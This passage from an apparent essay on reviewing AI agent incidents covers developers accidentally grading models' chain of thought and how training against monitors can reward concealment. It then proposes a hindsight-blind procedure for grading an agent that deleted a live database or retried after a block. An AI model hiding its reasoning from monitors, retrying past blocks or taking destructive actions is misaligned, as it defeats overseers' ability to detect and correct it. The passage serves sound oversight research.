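Large developers have applied similar pressure by accident. Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8 per cent of a Claude Mythos model's reasoning to the system that set its rewards, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's policy is not to penalise misaligned reasoning during this kind of training, but it also disclosed that it had accidentally graded some reasoning, according to Traders Union's *OpenAI discloses accidental chain of thought grading affecting released AI models*. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's evidence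 that the error had not made the models harder to monitor and mostly agreed with its analysis. OpenAI's *Reasoning models chain of thought controllability* describes its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor today, but warns that this could change.

A developer that grades severity by the attempt should therefore keep the monitor's reading of the agent's reasoning out of the training reward. The developer can still fix the conditions that led to the attempt, for instance by giving the agent a way to end an impossible task. Some pressure toward concealment will remain, because a manager who repeatedly chooses the model version with the fewest flags may end up choosing the one that conceals the most.

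### Grading the conduct before learning the result

Because of hindsight, a reviewer who knows that the database is gone may find the agent's reasoning more careless than it really was. One remedy is to hide the result until the reviewer has graded the conduct:

1. A colleague cuts the log at the moment the agent sent the command and removes anything that reveals what happened next.
2. The reviewer grades the conduct and estimates how likely the command was to cause harm, using only what the agent could have known.
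3. The reviewer reads how the agent responded to any block or error, and adjusts the conduct grade if it retried or withdrew.
4. The reviewer learns the final result and grades the harm. Any later change to the conduct grade needs a written reason.

The third step is necessary because some of the most revealing conduct comes after the command. In the first two steps, the reviewer shouldn't be able to tell the successful deletion in A from the blocked one in B, so both should start with the same conduct grade. Gomez and colleagues used a related safeguard when testing their framework for escalating incidents. For each event, they considered what evidence had been available at different times.

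Hiding the result is difficult when everyone in the company already knows about the outage. An outside reviewer may help, or an AI model that sees only the shortened log, although an AI grader can also make mistakes. The company can also test its reviewers by giving half of them a log that ends with a deletion and the other half the same log with the ending changed to a block. If the first group gives higher conduct grades, the result is influencing them. Showing each reviewer both endings may reduce the effect, as comparing two stories did in the experiments on blame.

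Even so, the result can be evidence about the conduct. Schulhofer accepts that people who cause harm have, on average, taken greater risks than people who don't. But he uses studies of shootings in Chicago to show how weak that evidence can be in a single case. Several wounds to the head or chest from a .38 calibre gun killed the victim 68 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for one .22 calibre wound to the abdomen, back or neck. Less dangerous attacks were so much more common that they caused most of the deaths, so inferring an especially dangerous attack from a death would have been wrong more than half the time.

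Schulhofer suggests that harm should create, at most, a presumption that either side can challenge. A defendant who killed someone could show that the attack was not of the most dangerous kind, and a prosecutor could show that an attack was extremely dangerous even though the victim survived. A reviewer could use a similar presumption when an agent's logs are incomplete. A lost database would get a high provisional conduct grade, which the company could lower by producing logs that showed an honest mistake. A blocked command would start with a lower grade, which the reviewer would raise if the agent had identified the data as live in its reasoning.
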